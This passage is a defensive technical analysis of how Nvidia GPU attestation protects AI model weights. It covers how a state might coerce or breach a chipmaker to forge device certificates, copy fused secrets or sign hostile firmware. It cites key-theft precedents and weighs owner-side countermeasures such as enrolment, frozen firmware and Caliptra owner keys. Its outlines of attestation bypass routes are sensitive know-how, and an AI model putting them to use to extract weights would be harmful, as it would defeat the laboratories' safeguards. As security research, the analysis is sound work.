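An attacker who can certify false devices, copy device secrets or issue false verdicts can therefore defeat the GPU part of the release decision. To benefit from the approval, the attacker also needs something in the data centre to receive the weights, and a dishonest operator already has that.

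Control of the keys is less useful to an outside attacker if the laboratory runs the host itself in its own guarded building. The attacker would get nothing from false certificates or copied secrets until somebody swapped a card or tapped the connection between the processor and the GPU. Some changes to the chip, such as a hidden test port or a circuit that reveals a key through its power consumption, also require physical access to exploit. Hostile firmware does not, because the laboratory might install it as an update, but the weights would still have to leave through a network that the laboratory controls.

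Nvidia has the same powers over its newer B200 and B300 systems. These systems do encrypt the traffic between GPUs, which an intruder could tap in the eight-GPU Hopper mode without any of Nvidia's keys.

The table also shows why the processor's vendor matters. An attacker who controlled both Intel and Nvidia would not need access to the data centre. They could use a computer anywhere to impersonate a genuine processor with eight genuine GPUs, and the key server would send that computer the decryption key. An attacker who controlled Nvidia and had one extracted Intel key could do the same, unless the laboratory kept a list of its processors.

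### Would a state need the keys?

A state that can coerce or penetrate Nvidia presumably has more direct ways to get a model's weights. It might recruit an engineer at the laboratory, break into the network where the model was trained, or exploit a bug in the software that serves it. If the laboratory is in the state's territory, the state may be able to order it to hand over the weights.

Often it would be. A state that controls the data centre can attack the processor's memory with an interposer like DDRop's, and it would be foolish to spend Nvidia's keys on the same job. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that confidential computing was not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a secure weight module instead, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside. While processors remain this weak, the GPU's keys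 are not the first thing a laboratory should worry about. (The secure weight module would also use cryptographic attestation, so somebody would have to build it and look after its keys.)

But the objection assumes that the easier routes stay open. Laboratories that aim for SL5 are trying to close them by vetting staff, isolating networks and guarding buildings. The better they do this, the more attractive the chipmaker becomes as a target by comparison. A laboratory can't make Nvidia's signing keys safer by spending more on its own security.

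A stolen provisioning key could also give wider access than most other methods, because it could work against every laboratory that uses the same GPUs, as well as Nvidia's other customers. An informant gives access to only one laboratory, and perhaps only until they change jobs. A state might well acquire the key for ordinary espionage, and using it against model weights would then take little extra effort.

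Each use of the chipmaker's keys in an attack risks discovery, which could end the method everywhere at once. A state would probably save it for its most valuable targets, which suggests a few careful thefts rather than a general collapse of attestation. Those targets could easily include the weights of a leading model, since a thief needs to copy them only once.

The attacker would also have to keep the attack secret. The NCSC doubts that collusion could stay secret, and that doubt is strongest for a change to the chip's design, which many engineers would see. Copying a signing key might take only one insider, so it could be easier to hide.

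The objection is weakest when the laboratory's model runs in another country or on the premises of a customer that a foreign government can direct. That government can take control of the host and enter the building at will, but it may have no informant in the laboratory and no legal power over it. ANSSI tells users not to rely on confidential computing if the provider may be hostile, so it would advise against this arrangement. But Nvidia is designing for a similar one, offering to protect a laboratory's most advanced model on a customer's own site. If processor makers fix their memory encryption, the chipmaker's keys may be the main thing such a government still lacks.

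## How a state could coerce or penetrate a chipmaker

A state that wants to misuse Nvidia's signing keys can order the company to cooperate, win over people inside it, or break in. If it uses an order, it could demand one signature, on a false device certificate or a list of approved firmware, instead of the keys themselves. A judge might see that as a much smaller request, although one signature could be enough to release a model's weights.

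### What a government could order

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government order an "electronic communication service provider" to help it gather foreign intelligence by targeting foreigners outside the United States. The order can demand "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary", and the company must keep the surveillance secret. In 2024 the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act widened the definition of a provider to include any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications, apart from a few exceptions such as homes, hotels and restaurants.

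The statute's new wording doesn't mention manufacturers or chips, and a company that sells a processor and has nothing more to do with it is hardly a service provider with access to the equipment. Techzine, a European technology site, therefore goes beyond the text when it reports that this change explicitly brings in hardware manufacturers, so that Intel and AMD can receive secret orders to cooperate with American intelligence agencies.

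Nvidia, however, stays involved with its GPUs after the sale. It runs the cloud verifier and the revocation service, rents out computing power, and collects data from customers' GPUs through monitoring software. Government lawyers could argue that this makes Nvidia a service provider with access. In April 2024 the Justice Department promised Congress to apply the clause only to the type of company involved in one secret court case, reportedly an operator of data centres. This makes an order to a chipmaker less likely, but a later administration could drop the promise.

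Even then, the order would have to support surveillance of a foreign target abroad, so the government couldn't lawfully use section 702 to copy an American laboratory's weights from a data centre in Texas. It might use the section against a foreign laboratory if it could show that the weights were foreign intelligence information. No public ruling settles whether "assistance" includes signing a false certificate. A company can contest an order before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, but its customers would not know about the order. The 2024 law was due to expire in April 2026, and Techzine reports that Congress extended it by 45 days while it debated reforms, so anyone who relies on the clause should check its current wording.

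The nearest public precedent for an order to sign hostile firmware is from 2016, when the FBI wanted to open an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. The phone could erase its data after too many wrong passcodes. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to supply a signed software file that would remove this limit and let the FBI try passcodes by computer. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. Apple could tie the file to that one phone and keep it on Apple's premises.

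Apple refused, estimating that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks and arguing, among other things, that forcing a company to write and sign code was compelled speech. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on it. Meanwhile, a magistrate judge in New York had refused a similar request in a drug case.

In a 1977 case about the New York Telephone Company, the Supreme Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden was, and whether the government needed its help. Nvidia could argue that selling a GPU doesn't connect it to whatever the buyer does, and that it could lose customers worldwide if anyone discovered one false signature. An order to certify a GPU that doesn't exist would also go further than the order to Apple, because it would force Nvidia to sign a false statement.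 But the work would take minutes, and a court could hear the application in secret.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 comes closer to letting the government order a company to redesign its product. A "technical capability notice" can require a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to remove encryption that the operator itself applied, so that it can comply with later warrants. A minister issues the notice, a judicial commissioner must approve it, and the recipient may not reveal its existence without permission.

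In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Britain had served Apple with such a notice, demanding access to encrypted cloud backups worldwide. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users and challenged the notice before a tribunal, which refused to keep even the existence of the case secret. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but the Financial Times later reported a new notice that covered only British users.

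A chipmaker isn't obviously a telecommunications operator, though Nvidia's online services might bring it closer to the definition. Removing encryption is also different from forging a signature. But the case is still relevant because a democratic government secretly ordered a foreign company to change a product for customers in other countries, and the public learned of it through a leak.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is vaguer and potentially wider. Article 7 obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work and to keep its secrets, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The law doesn't mention keys, signatures or back doors, and it requires the agencies to act lawfully and respect rights. Lawyers commissioned by Huawei concluded that Chinese law did not let the government order equipment makers to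 plant back doors. Critics reply that the wording matters little if a company has no independent court to turn to. The critics seem right about the practical risk, even if the lawyers read the text correctly.

The Chinese law could reach Nvidia's suppliers and employees in mainland China, though it does not apply directly to the company's headquarters in California. If Nvidia certifies GPUs at the factory, as it does with its switch trays, a government might get what it needs from the few people who maintain one factory's signing equipment. In that case, the company's nationality would offer little protection.

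Governments can also pressure a chipmaker without using any of these laws. Nvidia needs export licences from Washington and wants access to the Chinese market, which gives both governments leverage. If a company agrees to help as a favour, there is no order for it to challenge and no court record.

### Nvidia between Washington and Beijing

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a GPU the company designed for China to comply with US export limits. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the regulator complained of "serious security issues". The regulator said American AI experts had claimed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, but it cited no tests of its own.

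The suspicion had some basis in American politics. Earlier that year Bill Foster, a member of Congress and former particle physicist, had told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed to track them, and independent experts had agreed. Foster was planning a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that days after the summons, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips to track their location better.

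In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, denied that the company's GPUs had any of the three and argued that they never should. His main example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the authorities to obtain its keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and customers didn't trust it. Reber distinguished such hardware from features like "find my phone", which the owner can choose to use.

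The argument is sound, and Nvidia has strong commercial reasons to mean it. But the denial is weak evidence about the chips, because customers can't inspect the circuits or the closed firmware, and a company under a secret order might have to publish the same words.

Nvidia responded to smuggling with monitoring software that customers could see. In December 2025 it announced an optional, read-only monitoring service for GPU fleets and repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking. Fleet Intelligence, as the service is called, became generally available in 2026. An open-source program on each server sends data to Nvidia's cloud, where customers can see the condition of their GPUs and roughly where they are. Nvidia says the service also checks the GPUs' integrity every day or on demand, using the same device certificates, reference values and cloud verifier as confidential computing. These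 checks work on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on Hopper.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date, and cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

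A verifier can check a GPU's location by timing its signed reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and has to go both ways, so a GPU that answers within *t* milliseconds can be at most 100*t* kilometres away. Placing it within 20 miles (32 kilometres) would require a reply in about a third of a millisecond. That precision is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not a guarded data centre from a warehouse across town. The method also assumes that the signing key has stayed in the GPU, because a smuggler with a copy could answer from an ordinary computer near the measuring station.

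In less than a year, software that Nvidia had presented as optional became a condition of business for some customers. Customers know about the software and can read the code of the program on their servers, so it isn't a back door in Reber's sense. But Reber's distinction depended on the user's consent, and a neocloud that needs Nvidia's GPUs can hardly refuse.

The Chip Security Act would legally require this kind of monitoring for exported AI chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*) would give the US Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. A study of stronger mechanisms could take two years from enactment, and the department could then take up to two more to require them.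 Exporters would have to report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries, including in cases of tampering.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster's account is plausible because Fleet Intelligence already does part of the required tracking, but he is a sponsor of the bill.

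Supporters deny that the bill would create a back door. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* describes the bill as explicitly forbidding kill switches, but the text it quotes says only that the Act "may not be construed as requiring" them. This clause would stop the Commerce Department from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but wouldn't prevent another law from requiring one or a chipmaker from adding one. Foster also plans a stricter bill, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate and a check before they could connect.

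By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it, and that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave his approval on 3 December. Congress had not yet published the final text or passed the bill.

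A public mandate of this kind, unlike a secret order, lets customers read it and avoid the product, engineers test how the product works, and companies lobby against the mandate. Another public requirement is the US rule, reported by Newsday in January 2026, that H200 chips must undergo third-party review before export to China. A Chinese buyer may not trust the reviewer, but knows that the review took place.

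A public mandate can still make a later secret order more useful. If chips need a current licence to operate, a government could secretly order whoever runs the licensing service to refuse one customer. If location checks require new firmware, somebody has to sign it, and the signer could also receive a secret order. Beijing's complaint about the H20 therefore makes more sense as a warning about what Washington might require than as a description of the chip.

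### European clouds on American processors

European governments face a similar problem with an ally, the United States. SecNumCloud, the French agency ANSSI's certification scheme for cloud providers, has nearly 1,200 requirements, some of which aim to protect providers from American law. According to Techzine, the requirements don't cover the processor. In December 2025 S3NS, a joint venture between the French company Thales and Google Cloud, became the first hybrid provider to obtain the certificate.

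John Goodacre, a professor of computer architectures, is most concerned about Intel's Management Engine, a small computer inside the processor that runs beneath the operating system. It can share the host's network address, so a firewall can't easily separate its traffic from the host's. Aurélien Francillon, a security researcher at EURECOM who has built firmware back doors as demonstrations, accepts the danger but compares it to a back door in a room inside a castle. An attacker first has to get past the isolated networks and the monitoring, which Goodacre thinks a state would be able to do.

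How well network isolation protects model weights depends on who runs the network. It would help a French laboratory that kept its GPUs in its own building, even if they had hostile firmware, because the weights would have no easy way out, but it would not help a laboratory whose cloud provider was working with the attacker. Goodacre's argument also applies only imperfectly to GPUs, because they normally reach the network through their host.

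ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, has said openly that every cloud service relies on components that Europe doesn't fully control, and that SecNumCloud is a cybersecurity tool, not an industrial policy. This is a fair defence, because a certificate that protects a provider from legal demands is useful even if the provider's processors come from California. But the certificate doesn't protect customers from the chipmaker.

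In *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty*, slides for an IETF meeting in July, Sardar (2026) calls European sovereignty "broken" because confidential computing requires trust in chipmakers outside Europe. Europe does depend on these chipmakers, though that isn't evidence that any of them has abused its position. Replacing their processors would be slow. Francillon expects competitive data-centre chips based on RISC-V, an open processor design, to take decades.

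### How earlier break-ins came to light

A state that can't or doesn't want to order the company to cooperate can try to steal the chipmaker's keys or gain control of the company. The cases below include thefts from companies whose main business was security and two breaches at Nvidia.

| Case | What the outsiders obtained | How long it went unnoticed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG, from 1970 | Secret ownership of a maker of cipher machines | Decades, despite suspicions | Journalists obtained intelligence histories in 2020 |
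| Gemalto, 2010–11 | Reportedly, secret keys of SIM cards | About four years | Documents leaked by Edward Snowden |
| RSA, 2011 | Secret values behind SecurID login tokens | Probably days or weeks | RSA's security staff noticed the intrusion |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Use of its signing keys; at least 531 false certificates | A month inside the company, ten weeks in public | A browser warning in Iran |
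| Nvidia, 2022 | Two code-signing certificates with their keys, passwords and source code | Probably days | Nvidia noticed, and the hackers boasted |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A key for signing login tokens | A month of known use; the date of the theft is unclear | An alert at the US State Department |
| Nvidia Brev, 2026 | Possibly SSH keys for customers' machines | Up to 16 days | Nvidia detected unauthorised activity |

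RSA's case is the closest parallel to a theft of fused device secrets. Each SecurID token calculated a changing login code from a secret value, and RSA kept copies of those values. According to Andy Greenberg's 2021 account in Wired, intruders got in when an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet, and they eventually reached the server that held the copies. An RSA analyst found the stolen file on a server the intruders were using and tried to delete it, but they had moved it moments earlier. RSA disclosed the breach in March 2011. It didn't offer to replace tokens widely until June, after it confirmed that attackers had used the stolen data against the defence company Lockheed Martin.

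RSA's customers could have kept their tokens safe and still been exposed. GPU owners would be exposed in the same way if Nvidia keeps copies of device secrets, so it matters that Nvidia has not said whether it does.

Secrets can also leak on the way from the factory to the customer. In 2015 The Intercept reported, based on Snowden's documents, that British and American intelligence had stolen SIM-card keys while the card maker Gemalto was sending them to phone companies. Gemalto accepted that the agencies had probably attacked it but said that they had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. Outsiders still can't tell which account is right. A chip that generates its own key and never exports it would avoid this danger.

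DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, kept its signing keys in hardware security modules, which are designed to prevent keys from being copied. The intruder could use the keys without copying them because, according to Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, he or she controlled the servers that sent the modules signing requests. DigiNotar noticed false certificates in July 2011 and revoked those it found, but did not disclose the breach. It missed a certificate for Google's websites, which was used in August against some 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. The deception ended because Google's browser had its own list of keys for Google's sites and warned a user in Iran that the certificate was wrong.

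Investigators also found serial numbers on DigiNotar's systems that matched no known certificate. Its revocation service had to switch from rejecting known bad certificates to accepting only known good ones, because it would otherwise have approved certificates that nobody knew existed. A stolen Nvidia provisioning key would create the same problem of revoking unknown certificates.

A group that Microsoft linked to China used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge login tokens with valid signatures and read email at 22 organisations, including the State Department. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft should have retired the key long before. It was meant for consumer accounts, but a software error let it open business accounts too. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it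 had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. A laboratory could similarly set an alert for when a GPU appears in an unexpected place or requests a key at an unexpected time.

The NCSC reasonably doubts that a vendor could keep collusion secret, but Crypto AG is a strong counterexample. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss company in 1970 and sold weakened cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1977 the company fired an engineer who had apparently repaired the weaknesses in Syria's machines. Other employees and some customers were suspicious, yet sales continued for decades. The comparison with Nvidia is imperfect because Nvidia is far larger and attracts scrutiny from far more researchers.

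In 2022 a gang called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and published two certificates for signing Windows software and their private keys. Criminals soon used them to sign malware. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them. Neither certificate belonged to the GPU's attestation chain.

A more recent breach affected Brev, Nvidia's cloud platform for developers. Unauthorised activity from 4 to 20 October 2026 may have exposed SSH keys, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*. Nvidia replaced the keys and found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Nothing in the report connects Brev to the systems that certify GPUs.

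Spies may also approach a company's people. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, and he returned eleven days later. In *NVIDIA Board Reinstates Jensen Huang*, Tsai (2026) quotes the board, which had heard from senior US officials, as confident that his return posed no national security risk. An independent investigation continues, and Tsai found the press coverage contradictory and poorly sourced. According to Global Rift's *The Man Nvidia Couldn't Let Go* (2026), US officials have told Congress they have no evidence that Beijing directed the relationship behind the reports. The case doesn't involve signing keys, and a spy who wanted those would probably get further with an engineer who runs the signing systems.

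There is no public evidence that anyone has compromised the keys behind Nvidia's attestation. How reassuring that is depends on how likely a theft would be to become known. Suppose the chance of a past theft is *p*, and the chance that the public would have heard of it by now is *q*. Given that the public has heard nothing, the chance of a theft becomes

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

With *p* at 5% and *q* at 50%, the result is about 2.6%, so the silence would at most halve the risk. These numbers are only illustrative. A state that stole the keys for espionage would try to stay quiet, so *q* might be much lower. Lapsus$ wanted attention, so its thefts are weak evidence of how visible a quieter theft would be.

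### Replacing a lost key

If a thief copied a GPU provisioning authority's key, Nvidia could recover without replacing any GPUs. Nvidia would revoke the authority's certificate, which would also invalidate the certificates of the genuine GPUs below it. It could then use a new authority to sign new certificates for the same device keys. The GPU's public key and certificate are stored outside the fuses, so a driver or firmware update could presumably deliver the new certificates.

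To issue new certificates after a theft, Nvidia would need a trustworthy list of the keys of the GPUs that actually left the factory. If the thief had also altered the production records, Nvidia might issue a genuine certificate to a fake GPU. A laboratory that had recorded its GPUs' public keys on delivery could check Nvidia's list against its own.

Losing the root key would be worse, because each verifier has its own copy of the root certificate and would need a new one. Browser makers began removing DigiNotar's root within days of the public discovery, but DigiNotar's certificates stayed in use somewhat longer in the Dutch government, which relied on them for many online services. Nvidia's customers would face the same choice between removing the root and keeping services running, on a larger scale. Removing the root would stop new key releases to every GPU that depends on it, so some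 laboratories would be tempted to wait.

A stolen firmware-signing key may be impossible to retire, because the chip checks the key against a value fixed at manufacture. Designers can include spare keys and a fuse that disables the old one. Without these, the chip will accept firmware signed by the thief for as long as the chip works. In 2023 a ransomware gang leaked keys belonging to the computer maker MSI, including some for Intel's Boot Guard, which checks a computer's start-up firmware. The matching values were already fixed in the hardware of more than a hundred MSI products, so an ordinary update could not replace them. Nvidia doesn't document whether its GPUs have spare keys.

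Attestation would normally expose the thief's firmware, unless that firmware runs early enough to falsify later measurements or to use the device key. Whether Nvidia's design prevents this depends on details of the boot sequence that the company does not disclose.

A GPU's fused secrets cannot change. A firmware update gives the GPU a new attestation key, but a thief who has the fused secret can calculate that key too. Nvidia would have to revoke the GPU's certificate. The GPU could still do ordinary work, but a key server that checks for revocation would never send it weights again.

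For one GPU, that is a small loss. If thieves copied a whole database of secrets, as they did at RSA, every GPU whose secret was in it would need replacing. RSA could mail out new tokens, but 100,000 new GPUs would cost $3 billion at an illustrative price of $30,000 each, and Nvidia might take months to supply them.

### Moving deployed chips to new signatures

Breaking the signature method mathematically would be like stealing all these keys at once. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a number *d* and the public key is a point *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a publicly known fixed point. The method is secure only because nobody knows a practical way to calculate *d* from *Q*. A large quantum computer could do so, and a better algorithm might. Certificates contain *Q*, so an attacker could then calculate the private keys of GPUs and certificate authorities from their public certificates,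 without coercing or hacking anybody. A large quantum computer would also break RSA signatures, which the GPU uses to check part of its firmware.

In December 2026, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led American officials to urge a faster switch to new algorithms, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Because the discoveries are unpublished, a GPU owner can't judge how long current algorithms will remain secure.

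Nvidia can change some of the signatures fairly easily. Its own servers supply the reference values, revocation answers and verdicts, so it could sign them with a new method and update the verifiers. One candidate is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024. NIST said in December 2026 that it remained confident in its standards after new research on the mathematics behind them. The SHA-384 hashes can stay, because known quantum attacks weaken them far less than they weaken the current signatures.

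The attestation key might also be able to move to ML-DSA, which generates its keys from a short random seed. New firmware with enough memory and access to the right secret could in principle produce an ML-DSA key from the seed that the GPU already derives for its attestation key. ML-DSA signatures are much longer, up to 4,627 bytes compared with 96 for P-384, but the latest version of SPDM supports them.

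The obstacle is the device key, an elliptic-curve key in fuses that has to certify the new attestation key. An attacker who had calculated the device key could certify an ML-DSA key of their own, so the new signature would add no security. Nvidia could avoid this by having each GPU generate a new long-term key now, while the old signatures are still reliable, and certifying it under a new authority. Once attackers could calculate device keys, Nvidia could no longer tell a genuine GPU's certification request from an impostor's unless someone checked the hardware in person.

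Parts of the boot process may not be replaceable. If the read-only code in the chip accepts only an older kind of signature, no update can make it accept a newer kind. On boards with an external security chip, that chip might be able to apply a stronger check first, if it can be updated. Deployed GPUs can therefore probably make part of the switch to newer signatures, but how much depends on features that Nvidia hasn't described publicly.

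New signatures also wouldn't protect old traffic. A dishonest operator can already record an H100's encrypted traffic, including the key exchange that protects it. That exchange likely uses elliptic curves, so if those curves are later broken, the operator could decrypt the model's weights from the recording.

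## Keys and security chips held by the hardware's owner

A company that buys GPUs can't protect Nvidia's keys, but it can rely on them less after delivery. The main way to do this is enrolment, in which the company checks each GPU thoroughly when it arrives, records the GPU's public key, and afterwards accepts only GPUs whose keys it has recorded. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops standards for data-centre hardware, has drafted a specification for this, with contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom.

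### Enrolling each GPU on arrival

Under the draft, the owner issues its own certificate for each device. A laboratory could apply the idea to its Nvidia GPUs like this:

1. Staff install the GPU in an isolated machine in the laboratory's own building.
2. The machine requests an attestation report and makes all the usual checks.
3. Staff compare the card with the purchase records and record the public half of its device key.
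4. The laboratory's own certificate authority signs a certificate for that public key.
5. From then on, the laboratory's verifier accepts a report only if an enrolled device key has certified the attestation key that signed it.

The verifier can store the new certificate so that the GPU doesn't have to, although the Open Compute Project considers it more practical in many cases for the device to hold its own copy.

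Let *D*(*x*) be the device key behind the evidence *x*, and let *L* be the laboratory's list. The new rule is

Accept′(*x*) = Accept(*x*) AND *D*(*x*) ∈ *L*

Someone with a stolen provisioning key can make Accept(*x*) true for an invented GPU, but can't add the GPU to *L*. The verifier has to apply the rule to the raw report. If it instead reads the GPU's identifier from a token issued by Nvidia's cloud verifier, a token with a false verdict could contain an identifier from *L*.

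Enrolment still relies on Nvidia's certificates, but the Open Compute Project describes this trust as "point-in-time". Suppose a laboratory enrols a thousand GPUs in March and a thief copies a provisioning key in June. The thief's false GPUs can't pass as any of the thousand. However, any GPU that arrives after the theft, including a replacement for a broken card, needs more careful checks.

Staff who have the card in front of them don't have to rely on the certificate alone. They know the card exists, which rules out a fake GPU that is only software on a distant server. An attacker would need either a physical counterfeit that could do a GPU's work or a way to tamper with the enrolment machine.

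Enrolment doesn't stop an attacker who copied the GPU's secret before delivery, or one who can get Nvidia to sign and approve hostile firmware.

The list also protects only the party that controls it. A laboratory that puts its model on a customer's premises gains nothing from a list the customer keeps, so it should enrol the GPUs itself before they go to the customer. A laboratory that rents GPUs has to visit the data centre or trust the operator's records.

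### Freezing the firmware

The laboratory can also record the firmware hashes at enrolment and archive the driver package, the VBIOS and Nvidia's reference values. Its verifier then compares later reports with this record instead of Nvidia's current list. If somebody signs hostile firmware and gets its hash onto Nvidia's list, the verifier still rejects it.

A laboratory that signs its own copy of Nvidia's reference hashes can keep using a version after the certificates for Nvidia's files expire. The copy is also useful as evidence if Nvidia's service later supplies different hashes for the same version.

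The owner can tie a certificate to particular firmware by certifying the GPU's attestation key instead of its device key. The attestation key changes with the firmware, so its certificate works only while the firmware measurements stay the same, whereas a certificate for the device key stays valid whatever firmware the GPU runs. The Open Compute Project calls a certificate that stops working after a firmware change "deactivated" and warns that this isn't revocation, because the certificate works again if somebody reinstalls the old firmware. An owner who finds a flaw in the old version must therefore revoke its certificate separately.

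Freezing the firmware has a drawback, because new firmware often fixes security flaws. When Nvidia announces a serious flaw, the laboratory has to choose between firmware that attackers know how to exploit and new firmware that it can't inspect. A state that controlled Nvidia's signing process could put hostile code in an update that also fixed a real flaw. The laboratory should probably still install most security updates, after comparing their hashes with those of the updates other customers received.

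The table shows what each measure does against someone who gains control of Nvidia's keys after enrolment, if the laboratory checks the raw reports itself.

| Vendor power | Accepting only enrolled GPUs | Accepting only recorded firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Certify false devices | Blocks it | No effect |
| Copy device secrets | No effect, because the copied key is on the list | No effect, because the thief can sign the recorded hashes |
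| Sign hostile firmware | No effect | Blocks it, unless the firmware can falsify its own measurements |
| Approve false reference values | No effect | Blocks it |
| Falsify revocation answers | The laboratory can remove or keep a GPU on its own authority | The laboratory can do the same with a firmware version |
| Issue false verdicts | No effect on a laboratory that doesn't use them | No effect on a laboratory that doesn't use them |
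| Alter the chip design | No effect | No effect |

The laboratory should keep querying Nvidia's revocation service. It can treat a "revoked" response as a reason to withhold the weights and investigate, without treating a "good" response as proof that a key is safe.

### Certificate slots for owners and tenants

SPDM, the protocol that carries attestation reports, lets a device hold several certificate chains in numbered slots. *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots*, from the open-source hardware group CHIPS Alliance, describes one arrangement. Slot 0 holds the vendor's chain, and nobody can change it. Slot 2 holds the owner's chain, and slot 3 is for a tenant who rents the device. The tenant's slot would suit a laboratory that uses somebody else's GPUs.

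To fill slot 2, the owner first attests the device through the vendor's slot, then asks the device for a certificate signing request containing the public key the owner will certify. An ordinary request shows that somebody has the matching private key, but not that the key is inside the device. The Open Compute Project therefore has the device put the request and a nonce in a statement that it signs with a key the owner can already verify. The owner checks the statement, issues the certificate and installs it.

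The device must accept certificates only from the right party. The CHIPS Alliance warns that an attacker could otherwise install their own certificate or wear out the device's memory by writing to it repeatedly.

These standards are not finished. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) reports that SPDM has lacked basic commands for installing owners' certificates, so each vendor had to invent its own method. Early adopters can use custom messages, and the alliance expects version 1.5 of SPDM to include the missing commands. The Open Compute Project's draft still has "TODO" in its section on confidential computing, which model weights depend on.

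### Caliptra: adding the owner's secret

Owner certificates help against a copied secret only if the owner can also change the secret. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into their products, gives owners a way to change it. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog.

The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies two identities for each chip. The first is a device key that the chip derives from a secret *S*, fixed at manufacture. The second, the local device identity or LDevID, also depends on *E*, a random value that the owner has the chip write into its fuses after delivery. In simplified form, the seeds for the two keys are

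*k*₁ = KDF(*S*)

*k*₂ = KDF(*S*, *E*)

A thief who copied *S* at the factory can compute *k*₁ but not *k*₂. The chip has two 128-bit fuse slots for *E*. Even if only one is filled, *E* has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

The owner registers the local key and then accepts only reports that trace back to it. However, a thief with *S* could impersonate the chip during registration and submit a false local key. The owner therefore has to register the chip over a connection that outsiders can't intercept, such as a cable in a locked room. The owner must also refuse any other local key later, even if the device key has certified it.

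Caliptra's designers took theft by insiders seriously enough to tell chipmakers to consider whether factory equipment could leak *S* or put the same secret into several chips. But the design lets the chip generate *S* itself, receive it from factory equipment, or combine random values from both, so it doesn't guarantee that the chipmaker has no copy. The owner's value makes the choice of method less important.

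The protection has limits. The fuses can't be reset, so a second-hand buyer may find both slots full. Anybody who reads the fuses after the owner has filled them, for example during a repair, can calculate the local key. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) shows that the chipmaker also supplies the fuses and the noise source used for random numbers. An altered chip could therefore leak *E* or make it predictable.

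### Caliptra: requiring the owner's signature

The owner can also help approve firmware. Caliptra requires its own firmware to carry signatures from both the vendor and the owner, so a vendor under a secret order could not replace that firmware alone.

How well this works depends on where the chip gets the owner's public key. By default, Caliptra reads the key from the firmware package, so an attacker can supply a package signed with their own key. Caliptra attests the owner's key, so the attestation report would show the change, but the chip would still start. If the chipmaker provides fuses for a hash of the owner's key, Caliptra can block firmware that lacks the owner's signature.

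Fuses would tie the chip to one owner permanently. The CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes a reversible method, in which the owner's keys are in an ordinary file outside the chip. The chip authenticates the file with a key

*k* = KDF(*R*, *n*)

where *R* is a secret unique to the chip and *n* is the number of fuses it has blown to record changes of ownership. An odd *n* means that the chip has an owner. To release the chip, the owner signs a random challenge, and the chip blows another fuse. That changes *k*, so nobody can bring back the old file.

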